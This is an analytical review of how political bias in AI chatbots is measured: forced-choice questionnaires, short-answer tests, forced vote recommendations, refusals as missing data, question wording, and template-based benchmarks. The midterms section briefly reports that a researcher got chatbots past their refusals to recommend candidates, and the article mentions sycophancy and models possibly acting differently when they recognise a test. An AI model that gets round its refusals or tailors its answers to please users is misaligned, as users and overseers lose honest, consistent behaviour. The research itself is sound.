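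Röttger and colleagues report that the free-text answers were generally more right-wing and more libertarian. A tendency to disagree in free text would explain much of that, because under the test's scoring rule it probably moves the social score towards libertarian without moving the economic one. Their percentages are consistent with each model switching its answer on 13 social items, with 11 of GPT-3.5's switches and 9 of Mistral's going in the libertarian direction. Switching 13 random social items from "agree" to "disagree" would produce about 9 libertarian moves. On the economic items, the percentages are consistent with 4 rightward moves out of 6 for GPT-3.5 and 7 out of 10 for Mistral. If left and right moves were equally likely, at least that many would go right about one time in three for GPT-3.5 and one time in six for Mistral.

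The reversals are therefore stronger evidence than the apparent shift to the right. For about a third of the propositions, the stance researchers would have recorded depended on whether the model chose an option or wrote a post. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the settings that prompted the concern, and making "local rather than global claims" about their values. They also thought that later models, with more thorough training, might be more stable. The effect sizes they measured are specific to models that are long out of date.

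### The dispute over ChatGPT and the Democrats

One of the 12 articles in that review, *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023), had already caused a public argument. It reported that ChatGPT agreed with Democrats far more often than with Republicans. The prompt listed dozens of Political Compass propositions at once and told the model to write one line for each, giving the proposition, the model's own choice, an average Democrat's choice and an average Republican's choice, with no explanation.

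The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*. They objected first that the paper had tested the wrong model. Its results came from text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use. (The paper also tested text-davinci-002, which ran ChatGPT in its first few months.)

Narayanan and Kapoor then put the 62 propositions to ChatGPT directly. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered 5 outright, while GPT-3.5 declined on 33 and answered 24 outright. The remaining responses disclaimed personal opinions and then gave a view anyway. They defined declining broadly, to include answers that set out several viewpoints or reported what economists or scientists think. When they made the models pick an option, both answered about 80% of the time. The prompt in the paper got an answer every time, and they suspected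 that its rigid layout was the reason. Requests for a fixed format usually come from programmers whose software will read the output, so OpenAI had probably trained its models to comply with them.

Even these response rates depended on the procedure. Röttger and colleagues got almost no valid answers from GPT-4 with any of their forcing prompts, while AI Snake Oil reports a valid-answer rate of about 80%. The difference in prompts may fully explain the gap.

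Colin Fraser raised a separate, more serious objection. He kept the paper's format but reversed the order of the two parties, so the model gave the average Republican's choice before the average Democrat's. The model's own answers then agreed with Republicans most of the time. There was also strong evidence that the model lost track of the task partway through the long list and began to answer every question the same way. The forced format explains why the model gave an opinion at all, and Fraser's result suggests that the layout also determined which party the opinion matched. If so, the answers are not even weak evidence of a preference.

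Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that ChatGPT might well express liberal views to users, but that the paper provided little evidence of it. GPT-3.5 still gave direct answers to 39% of the questions, and they thought a chatbot should never give personal opinions on such questions. They also thought forced answers matter less in practice, because users rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions and any political influence is more likely to come from open-ended conversation.

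### Thirty words from the Washington Post's chatbots

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked models for short answers to political questions, without giving them a list of options (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper took the questions from an earlier study of perceived slant by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, and sent them to the models through their APIs. A system prompt limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, and told the model not to write in the first person or "give the essay a title". The earlier study used the same prompt with a higher word limit. A reporter read each answer and noted whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

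GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The percentages fit 24 of 30 answers, with 5 giving both sides and 1 giving only the right-leaning side. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%. Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. The Post asked every question five times and the shares stayed fairly stable, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the differences.

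OpenAI told the Post that it could not reproduce the findings. Anthropic said that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more room to add context. An independent replication later put both replies to the test by relaxing the conditions in stages:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
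| The Post's system prompt | about 80% | 38.0% |
| The same prompt without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions dropped | 15.8% | 0% |

The replication got much the same result as the Post when it used the Post's prompt, so the original finding was not a fluke. But most of that result depended on the prompt, as Anthropic had suggested. Removing the prompt altogether cut the left-only share by 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 29 for Claude.

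The word limit accounts for only part of that. In the replication, removing the prompt's other sentences one at a time suggested that the instruction about the title mattered more than the reading level. One possible reason is that the word "essay" leads a model to argue for one side, as essays often do. But the differences between these versions were within the margin of error, so nobody has established why a prompt with no political content had such a large effect.

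The last row of the table uses the same format with fewer questions. The replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. It dropped, for example, a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The Post's method counts an unqualified "no" to that question as left-leaning. The percentages are consistent with 150 answers per model before the cut (30 questions asked five times each) and 95 after it (19 questions). If those counts are right, GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers without the system prompt, 15 to the 19 questions that remained and 36 to the 11 that the replication dropped. All 14 of Claude's left-only answers were to dropped questions.

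Forcing short answers accounts for the fall from 80% to 34.0%, and dropping questions accounts for the further fall to 15.8%. There is a good case for dropping a question on which most voters of both parties agree, though it depends on where one places the political centre. The split between the two effects might have been different if the replication had dropped the questions first, but nobody has reported how GPT-5.5 answers the 19 remaining questions in 30 words.

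The replication also measured slant, which a count of the sides mentioned can miss. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescored the answers with a stricter rubric. It counted an answer as leaning left if it favoured the left-leaning arguments or did not seriously consider the right-leaning ones. Under this rubric, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left at least somewhat, although only 21.1% failed to present right-leaning arguments in substance. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 was 29.5%, and all of those answers seriously considered the right-leaning arguments. Another rubric, which rated each answer's overall position, placed 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre but only 10.5% solidly on the left.

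These figures fit the explanation that a tight format turns a slight preference into a full position. GPT-5.5 usually presented both sides and leaned moderately left without the restrictions, but when limited to 30 words it usually kept only the side it leaned towards. The Post's 80% is therefore a poor estimate of how one-sided ChatGPT's ordinary answers are, but a reasonable sign of which way they lean.

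The Post's test also supports a comparison between models, since they all had the same 30-word limit. Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time, so the limit makes balance difficult but not impossible. The limit also cannot explain why GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning side 24 times and only the right-leaning side once. When people want a short answer, the results with a word limit may be closer to what they would read than the results without one.

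### Forced votes in the 2026 midterms

In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, went further and asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 who to vote for in the coming US elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report, the prompt asked for one name and told the model not to hedge or list both sides without deciding. Convovo ran both models through their APIs and let them search the web.

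The results attracted attention because the two models favored opposite parties. GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok chose the Republican in 92%, a figure IBTimes UK used in its headline, *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). The models agreed in fewer than 10% of the races. Local politics had a limited effect, as GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

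Those percentages leave out the refusals. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news article, worked through the study's public data, which cover 479 races with three attempts at each, or 1,437 answers per model:

| Model | Chose the Democrat | Chose the Republican | Refused | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,082 | 29 | 313 | 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | 86 | 952 | 375 | 24 |

GPT chose the Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok chose the Republican in 66% of all its answers. Even when directly ordered not to hedge, each model made no choice in more than a fifth of its answers.

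At TechCrunch's request, Parikh reran 30 of the races without web search, this time giving the candidates' names. GPT chose the Democrat in 24, the Republican in 1, and declined in 5. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other 3. A full run of the 479 races gave similar results, according to 林, with Grok refusing all three attempts in 441 races and GPT doing so in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in the model itself, while Grok's comes from what it searches for and finds. Grok's searches had returned a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

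This conclusion is plausible but not certain. In the runs without search, the prompt also included the candidates' names and parties, which the original prompt had not, so two things changed at once. Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens of text that the researchers had not written and could not see. If that text contained instructions about search or politics, the result would partly reflect how the company had set up the API. Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies, describes an experiment in Japan in which search results may have played a similar role. Before the general election of February 2026, five models mostly directed voters with left-leaning views to the Japanese Communist Party, and the researchers attributed this to the information the models could reach.

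OpenAI replied that the study had tested a developer API with a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote. The evidence supports this for ordinary use of ChatGPT. Both companies' consumer apps refused Convovo's question. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) studied 160 people who asked election questions from their own ChatGPT accounts just before the vote. It found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

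The reply does not settle the matter, because Parikh later used simple prompts to get around the refusal in both apps, and the recommendations largely matched the earlier ones. Companies also build their own products on the API, where OpenAI's settings for ChatGPT do not apply. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the day before the election that chatbots were recommending candidates. A forced vote poorly describes what ChatGPT users see, but it does show which party GPT-6.1 Sol picks when a developer's prompt requires it to name one.

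### Refusals as missing data

A researcher who discards refusals and calculates percentages from the remaining answers gets an accurate result only if the refusals do not depend on which side the model would have taken. For example, a hypothetical model would give 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing answers if it answered all 100 questions. But it refuses more often when its answer would be right-wing, so it gives 40 of the left-wing answers and only 10 of the right-wing ones. The researcher would find that 80% of its answers are left-wing, although they would have been evenly split without refusals.

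How often a model refuses to answer varies with the question and the model. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked models which candidate fitted a given adjective. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* reports that "other" or "unsure" often made up more than 40% of the answers, that these answers were especially likely for words such as "ethical", "weak" and "incompetent", and that some models abstained much more than others. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused questions in two political quizzes, so their scores cover only the questions they answered.

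A simple calculation shows how much damage the refusals could do. Let s be the share of the given answers that favour one side, and r the share of all answers that are refusals. If the model had answered everything, the share for that side would lie between

s(1 − r) and s(1 − r) + r.

The lower limit counts every refusal as a choice for the other party, and the upper limit counts every refusal as a choice for the party the model favored. In Convovo's main run, leaving out the few choices of other candidates, GPT's share for Democrats would be between 76% and 98%, and Grok's share for Republicans between 67% and 94%. The refusals could therefore have inflated both headline figures, but even at the lower limits, GPT would mostly choose Democrats and Grok would mostly choose Republicans.

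The method is far less useful when a model refuses most of the time. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) asked models how far they agreed with 105 political statements and let them reply in free text. Another language model then sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". It put 92.55% of GPT-3.5's replies and 55.02% of a small Llama model's in the last category. At GPT-3.5's refusal rate, the two limits are more than 92 percentage points apart, and the remaining answers give almost no information about the missing ones.

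The researchers' solution was to measure avoidance and political direction separately. They used item response theory, a branch of test statistics that estimates the properties of the questions and of the respondents together. In the first stage, the probability that a model declines item i is

P(declines item i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(θ − βᵢ))).

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid such questions, βᵢ is the level of θ at which a model declines the item half the time, and αᵢ is how sharply the item separates models that tend to decline from those that tend to answer. (The paper prints this as a fraction with a minus sign in the denominator, which has to be a plus for the result to be a probability.) For an item with α = 2 and β = 0, a model with θ = 1 would decline 88% of the time and one with θ = −1 would decline 12%. Even models that usually decline will tend to answer an item with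 a high enough β.

The second stage uses only the answers in which the model took a position. It estimates a second θ, which places the model between left and right, with a generalized partial credit model. For each pair of neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", this has its own threshold βᵢⱼ:

P(the higher of the two) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(θ − βᵢⱼ))).

The step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can therefore be larger on one statement than on another, whereas the Political Compass fixes the points for each option in advance. Statements that better separate left-wing from right-wing models also count for more.

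To fit the two stages, Wachter and colleagues needed models with known leanings. They trained a liberal and a conservative version of both GPT-3.5 and Llama, and gave each a system prompt to reflect those values. These four models and the two originals each answered every statement 105 times. The trained versions rarely declined to answer, with rates from 0.42% to 12.56%. In the second stage, the original models scored between their liberal and conservative versions. The researchers concluded that ordinary models are less ideologically biased than earlier studies had suggested.

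The first stage supports a narrower version of that conclusion: when GPT-3.5 could reply freely, it seldom took a position on these statements. A forced choice would have hidden this. But GPT-3.5 could still favour one side when it does take a position, and the second stage is weak evidence against that. The liberal and conservative versions were deliberately partisan, so almost any ordinary model would fall between them, even one with a clear lean. GPT-3.5's place on the scale is also based only on the replies that took a position, about 820 out of 11,025 (roughly 7%).

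Separating the stages doesn't solve the missing-data problem either. The second stage estimates political direction from the answers the model gave, and it doesn't correct for a model that avoids one side's positions more than the other's. The researchers describe the work as a pilot study. A fuller version could let the probability of declining depend on the answer the model would otherwise have given, but that would require assumptions about answers nobody has observed.

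## How the wording of a question moves the answer

A researcher who drops the list of options still has to word the question, and can change the wording in three ways. A neutral paraphrase asks the same question in different words, such as "What do you think about the death penalty?" in place of "What is your view of the death penalty?" Swapping a contested term replaces one side's name for something with the other side's, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants". Adding a premise makes the question take a claim for granted, as in "Why does immigration lower wages?"

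A neutral paraphrase of a question should not change a model's stance, but a contested term or an added premise reasonably can. GPT-3.5 changed its answer about sex outside marriage when the prompt asked for its "view" instead of its "thoughts". The question was the same, so the fault lay in the measurement or the model. A contested term such as "illegal immigrants" also describes the people it names, so anyone who agrees with a statement that uses it partly accepts that description. A premise changes the question itself. If a question assumes that immigration lowers wages, a person can explain how that might happen and still want more immigration.

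Political questions seldom have a neutral wording, because opposing sides often use different names for the thing in dispute and the question has to use some name. A vaguer phrase does not always help. For example, "the severity of climate change" leaves open how severe it is, but many readers take it to mean that climate change is severe. Researchers therefore need to know how much such wording choices change the result.

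### Two names for the same thing

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of contested terms and premises with a set of questions called POLI-SHIFT. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three closed ones: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The questions cover ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Six, including climate, immigration and the war in Gaza, appear for all three countries. The others appear only where they apply, such as gun control in the United States and Brexit in the United Kingdom, which makes 23 combinations of topic and country.

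For each combination, the researchers prepared five pairs of questions that differ only in their contested terms. One pair asks about British military aid. In one version the aid goes to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and in the other it goes to "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation". The model either rated its agreement from 1 to 5 or wrote an answer of at most 50 words, which three language models scored on the same scale. The researchers ran each prompt five times.

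The researchers called one side of each issue the "pro" side and calculated

F = average stance with the pro side's wording − average stance with the anti side's wording.

An F of 0 means that the wording made no difference, and the largest possible value is 4. Averaged over the ten models and both formats, F was 0.74 for contested terms and 1.14 for premises. The averages conceal large differences:

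| Model | Terms, multiple choice | Terms, free text | Premises, multiple choice | Premises, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models (average) | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.79 |

A model's sensitivity to one kind of wording does not reliably predict its sensitivity to another. Contested terms barely changed Gemini's answers, but premises in free text changed them more than they changed the average open-weight model's. Contested terms had the largest effect on questions about Gaza (1.10) and gun control (1.01) and the smallest on immigration (0.28), although immigration is the textbook example of a topic with such terms. The effect hardly differed between the three countries.

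Macmillan-Scott and colleagues registered four predictions before collecting data. Two of these were that contested terms and premises would each move the stance towards the side they signal, and both held. F was positive in all 40 combinations of model, format and type of wording. In 38 of them it remained statistically significant under a stricter test that accounts for the dependence between questions on the same topic.

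The prediction that effects would be stronger in free text than in multiple choice failed. Premises had a larger effect in free text for eight of the ten models, but contested terms had a larger effect in multiple choice for nine. The fourth prediction, about the user's background, was only partly correct.

The researchers acknowledge that the paired terms are not exact synonyms. They had registered their prediction assuming that the meaning would stay constant, and later narrowed the claim to sensitivity to politically loaded wording. "Unprovoked invasion" gives a reason to help Ukraine that "special military operation" leaves out. A model could therefore produce a positive F by responding only to the reasons in the question, without inferring anything about the asker's politics.

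### How often an answer changes sides

An average shift of 0.74 could mean that support weakens or that it turns into opposition. To tell these apart, the researchers counted reversals, or pairs in which the two answers fall on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint. Contested terms alone reversed the open-weight models' stance in 16.9% of pairs (24.0% in multiple choice and 9.8% in free text). The three closed models reversed in 4.2% of pairs on average, but they differed widely. GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini reversed in at most 0.9%.

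POLI-SHIFT has no set of neutral paraphrases for comparison, but the direction of the reversals is good evidence that an arbitrary change of words would not have had the same effect. In free text, 7.2% of all pairs reversed in the direction that the wording predicts and 0.3% in the opposite direction. Random variation, or a general sensitivity to wording, should have produced about as many of each.

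The reversal rate depends heavily on which model scores the answers. For the open-weight models' free text, it was 7.8% with Command A as the only judge and 20.5% with Llama 4 Scout. The average effects are much more robust, since each judge alone gave a positive F for every model and type of wording, usually within about 0.1 of the published figure. A reversal depends on a threshold, so scoring an answer as 2 instead of 3 can create or remove one, but it changes an average only slightly.

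Any two judges put an open-weight model's answer in the same category (pro, neutral or anti) 70–78% of the time, but a closed model's answer only 40–58% of the time. Three members of the research team also scored 200 answers by hand, and their median score fell in the same category as the judges' median for 80.5% of the answers. All 200 came from open-weight models, so this check does not cover the closed models' answers, on which the judges disagreed most.

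### What the premise figure measures

Premises seem to shift answers more than contested terms do, but the shift is weaker evidence that a stance has moved, because the multiple-choice premises are separate statements, not matched versions of one question. For example, one pro-side statement is that immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in public benefits, while one anti-side statement is that immigration "depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers". To put both on one scale, the researchers reversed the scores of the anti-side statements, so an agreement score of 2 became a stance score of 4.

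With P as the average agreement with pro-side statements and A as the average agreement with anti-side ones, the effect is therefore

F = P − (6 − A) = P + A − 6.

F is twice the amount by which the model's average agreement with all the statements exceeds the midpoint of 3. For the open-weight models, P was 4.29 and A was 2.47, which gives the 0.76 in the table. A model that tended to agree with any statement would get a positive F, and so would one that rated each statement on the evidence and found more than half of them true. In neither case would the model's position on immigration policy have changed. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues make a similar point and calculate that cases where a model agreed with both sides' statements account for 38% of the open-weight effect. Matched pairs with contested terms avoid the problem, because both versions are about the same policy and a tendency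 to agree raises both scores equally.

In free text, the premise is part of the question. For example, the models had to answer "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A model that explains the supposed mechanism has done what the user asked, and a judge will probably score the explanation as anti-immigration. The average effect of 1.55 across the ten models therefore mostly reflects how readily they go along with a leading question, which matters to a user who asks one but is different from political leaning.

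### Adding a biography of the user

To test the prediction about the user, the researchers put a short biography before each question and kept the question's wording the same. A typical biography describes a liberal Black man in his 40s who completed secondary education. The researchers combined three ideologies, ten racial or ethnic groups, three genders, six ages and five levels of education to make 2,700 biographies, which they paired with questions from national election surveys.

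Stated ideology had a large effect. The stances expressed to liberals and to conservatives differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the six open-weight models with usable data, 0.68 in GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 in Claude Haiku 5.5. Depending on the model, ideology explained 10% to 37% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, while no other attribute explained more than 2%. Race, gender, age and education produced only small, inconsistent shifts, although the prediction had been that demographic details would move answers towards the views people associate with them.

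Refusals weaken part of this result. Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 17.9% of the questions with biographies, including 72% of those about abortion, and it refused conservative users more often than liberal ones (25.5% against 16.2%). After up to five more attempts, about 12% of its answers were still missing. If every missing answer had gone against the finding, the gap of 0.61 would vanish, but under milder assumptions it stays above 0.4. GPT-6 Luna answered almost everything, so assumptions about missing answers hardly change its gap. The researchers left Gemini out of this part because 41% of its prompts never produced a usable rating.

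### Prompts built from real chats

Few people ask a chatbot whether they should "somewhat favor" a policy. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test, *IssueBench*, from what people do ask. They collected the opening messages of 1.77 million chatbot conversations, kept the about 32,000 on political subjects, and grouped these by topic into 212 issues, such as "the legalization of marijuana".

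Four graduate students then turned the requests for writing help into templates by replacing the subject with a blank. They removed words that took a side but otherwise kept the original text. For example, a request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about" followed by the blank. The researchers wrote each issue in neutral, positive and negative versions, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining 3,916 templates with three versions of 212 issues gives 2,490,576 prompts. The researchers used 1,000 of the templates, or 636,000 prompts, to test ten models between November 2024 and July 2025.

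Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted the answers into refusals and five classes, from "only pro" through "neutral" to "only con". It often confused "only" with "mostly", but it almost never mistook support for opposition. If at least half of a model's answers on an issue fell into one class, the researchers counted that class as the model's default stance.

All ten models had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues when the prompt used the neutral version. A default stance can itself be neutral, so the models took a side less often than this figure suggests. GPT-4o-mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues, neutral on 69 and for or against on 111. Twenty-five of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism, on which hardly anyone wants a balanced essay. Even if all 25 are among the 111, GPT-4o-mini usually took a side on at least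 86 of the remaining 187.

Models mostly followed instructions to take a side, but not equally well on every issue. When asked to write favourably, GPT-4o-mini did so on 167 issues, though on 77 of these it usually added a point against. When asked to write unfavourably, it did so on 197, though on 86 of these it usually added a point in favour. Across the ten models, requests for a negative text produced a purely negative one less often on issues where the default texts were more one-sidedly positive (a correlation of −0.58). A user whose view opposes the default therefore tends to get a more hedged essay.

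For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with people who had voted on the website iSideWith. They scored each party's voters and each model from −1 to +1 by subtracting the share against from the share in favour. The models' scores were on average 0.27 from Democrats' and 0.77 from Republicans', and closer to Democrats' on all but three issues. The site's visitors choose to take part and the 20 issues are not a random sample, so the exact distances mean little, but a gap this wide would be hard to explain by those problems alone.

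IssueBench largely solves the problem of accidental phrasing by using 1,000 templates, so that no single one has much influence. But for any given issue, every template uses the same neutral name. The issues on which GPT-4o-mini wrote most favourably included goals such as "helping the homeless", "environmental sustainability" and "the reduction of carbon emissions". Those on which it was most consistently neutral included topics of debate such as "the ethics of abortion", "the ethics of genetic engineering" and "the societal impact of AI". An essay on "the ethics of" something will normally discuss both sides, whatever its author thinks, so the results can't separate the model's stance on abortion from its response to the word "ethics".

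### A neutral phrase that carries a side

In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) tested whether supposedly neutral names for a topic affect the result. A filler, the paper's term for the phrase that goes into the blank in a prompt template, has to identify the topic, fit every template and remain grammatical when the researcher adds a position such as "being justified". Few phrases meet all these conditions, and those that do often suggest a side. Two annotators who tried to recover the position each prompt was meant to express tended to read "the severity of" something as a claim that it was severe, and "the war in" a country as criticism of whoever was waging it.

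The study covers immigration, climate change, AI and the conflicts in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. Each topic has three types of request (help with writing, information and an opinion), and each type has a neutral version and one for each side. Chalkidis wrote 50 templated prompts for each combination, then had Claude Opus 4.8 write 50 more in the style of real chat messages. GPT 5.4 mini answered both sets, and three other models scored the answers from 1 (entirely on one side) to 5 (entirely on the other). GPT 5.4 mini's lean is its average score minus 3, so it runs from −2 to +2.

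These are the results for requests for information about climate change, where negative numbers mean that the answers stressed the urgency of climate action:

| Position in the prompt | Templated prompts | Generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| Change is severe and policy inadequate | −1.63 | −0.78 |
| Change is not severe and policy adequate | +0.13 | −0.02 |

A model would have a lean of −1.63 if 63% of its answers were entirely on the side of urgency and the other 37% mostly so, and a lean of −0.39 if 39% were mostly on that side and 61% were neutral. A reader would call the model an advocate based on the first figure and fairly balanced based on the second, yet both figures describe the same model's answers to neutral requests on the same topic.

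The neutral filler was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response". Chalkidis argues that the model takes this phrase to imply that climate change is severe. The table supports that explanation, because the neutral filler produced exactly the same lean as the filler that states the severity outright. Chalkidis had already discarded a version containing the word "severity", which produced even more one-sided answers.

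But the generated prompts may err in the other direction. One of the paper's neutral examples is "What was the Kyoto Protocol?" Almost any model could answer that without revealing a stance, whereas an answer about the appropriate response to climate change has to discuss what governments should do. If many of the generated prompts are like this one, part of the gap comes from asking less political questions. The comparison shows that how a researcher builds prompts can move the result by 1.24 points on a four-point range, but not which figure is closer to the truth.

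Across 18 neutral settings (six topics, each with three types of request), GPT 5.4 mini's lean was on average 0.48 from neutral with templates and 0.07 with generated prompts. The templated lean was further from neutral in 14 of the 18 settings. Climate change and Ukraine account for 85% of the difference between the methods. On the other four topics, the templated lean was on average only 0.09 from neutral. Fillers are therefore a serious problem for some topics and negligible for others, and a researcher cannot easily tell which in advance.

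When the prompt took a side, the two methods still differed by 0.41 points on average, but not in a consistent direction. The filler for the pro-Russian side was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine being justified". Requests for information containing this phrase produced a clearly pro-Ukrainian lean of 0.96, compared with 0.10 for the generated pro-Russian prompts. The word "invasion" may have had more influence than "justified".

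Grok 4.3 showed the same pattern in the neutral settings, at 0.36 from neutral with templates and 0.05 without. The problem is therefore not limited to one developer, but two models are too few to estimate its size for others. A single model wrote all the generated prompts, and no person checked the judges' scores. Chalkidis also wrote new fillers, which are longer and clumsier than most of those in IssueBench, so the figures do not measure the error in IssueBench's own results.

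### How easily people and models spot a template

Templated prompts might also distort the result by looking like a test. To find out how noticeable they are, Chalkidis made 120 sets of three prompts (one real, one templated and one generated) with the same topic and purpose. Three people and three language models ranked the prompts in each set by how likely a real user was to have typed them. Prompts could share a rank, including first place.

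| Judged most likely to be real | Real prompt | Templated prompt | Generated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 39.2% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| By language models | 39.5% | 15.5% | 45.0% |

Three people, all of whom work on AI-related subjects, found the generated prompts about as believable as the real ones and the templates less so. The language models drew the same distinction more sharply and agreed with one another much more, scoring 0.65 on Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.21 for the people. The people's low score may partly reflect how they approached the task, since 83% of their rankings contained a tie and one person noticed the repeated fillers but decided not to hold them against a prompt.

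A model that recognises a test might answer more cautiously than it would for a user. The ranking exercise does not show whether this happens, because it asked models to judge prompts, not answer them. In the neutral settings, the templated prompts produced more one-sided answers, so if recognition did make the models more cautious, the fillers had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

### What more prompts can and cannot repair

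Sampling many realistic prompts removes two weaknesses of questionnaires. It averages out accidents of phrasing, and it measures the model on tasks that people give it. Beyond that, as Messing found for prompts and judges, extra examples of one source of error do not reduce the error from another. If a researcher combines n_T templates with n_F names for the same issue, and ignores other sources of error, the variance of the average is roughly

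σ_T² / n_T + σ_F² / n_F,

where σ_T and σ_F are the standard deviations that templates and names cause in the score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard deviation is 1.2 across templates (σ_T) and 0.5 across names for the issue (σ_F). A thousand templates with one name give a standard error of 0.50, almost all of it due to the choice of name. Fifty templates with 20 names give the same number of prompts but a standard error of 0.20. IssueBench uses one neutral name per issue. Chalkidis wrote 20 versions of each filler for the ranking exercise but measured the models' stances with a single neutral phrase per topic. Varying the names would improve both designs with little extra work.

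Adding more names does not help if they all lean the same way, and even a large number of English prompts cannot show how a model answers in another language. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) compared models in two languages on issues related to the United States and China, and concluded that researchers need to measure political bias separately for each language and context.

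Using realistic prompts also has a drawback, because real users are not evenly divided. Of the 150 real prompts about immigration that Chalkidis found in chat logs, 52 favoured restriction, 12 favoured openness and 86 were neutral. A sample with those proportions would show the answers that users of those services receive. But since models often adjust to the side a prompt takes, the average answer would partly reflect the users' politics. A balanced sample avoids this by including a larger share of prompts from the rarer side than people send.

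Averaging the two sides' wordings does not produce a neutral question. In POLI-SHIFT, the pro side's wording and premises moved the stance 0.74 points from the answers to ordinary survey questions, while the anti side's moved it only 0.23 points the other way. The survey questions also asked about different details, so wording may not explain the whole imbalance. Where no neutral wording exists, asking in both sides' words and reporting both results is more informative. In multiple choice, this would show that Claude Haiku 5.5's two averages are 0.35 points apart and those of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash are 1.55 points apart, which a single score for each model would hide.

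## How the answer depends on who seems to be asking

The wording of a question also gives clues about who is asking. Someone who writes "the Kiev regime" probably sides with Russia, and someone who offers four options labelled A to D is probably running a survey. A language model computes its reply from the whole prompt, so these clues can change the answer even when the prompt doesn't describe the user.

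Models can infer a user's politics from their view on a single topic. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. The simulated user revealed a view on one topic over several messages and never named a party. When the user later asked the model to guess their position on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal), each step to the left in the abortion script raised the guess by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

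Training can make a model's answer depend on who seems to be asking. The people who rank answers during RLHF tend to prefer those that agree with them, so RLHF rewards agreement. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want.

Survey researchers have long had a similar problem with people, who may answer questions about race differently depending on the interviewer's race. Researchers typically measure these interviewer effects by keeping the questions fixed and varying who asks them, and Törnberg and Schimmel did the same with language models. The analogy is imperfect because a person presumably still has an opinion when no interviewer is present, whereas a model answers only in reply to a prompt, and any prompt may suggest something about its author.

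### The same questions from a different asker

Törnberg and Schimmel tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 in April 2026. They used the 62 Political Compass propositions, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. For the panel questions, they used Santurkar and colleagues' distance measure to calculate whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

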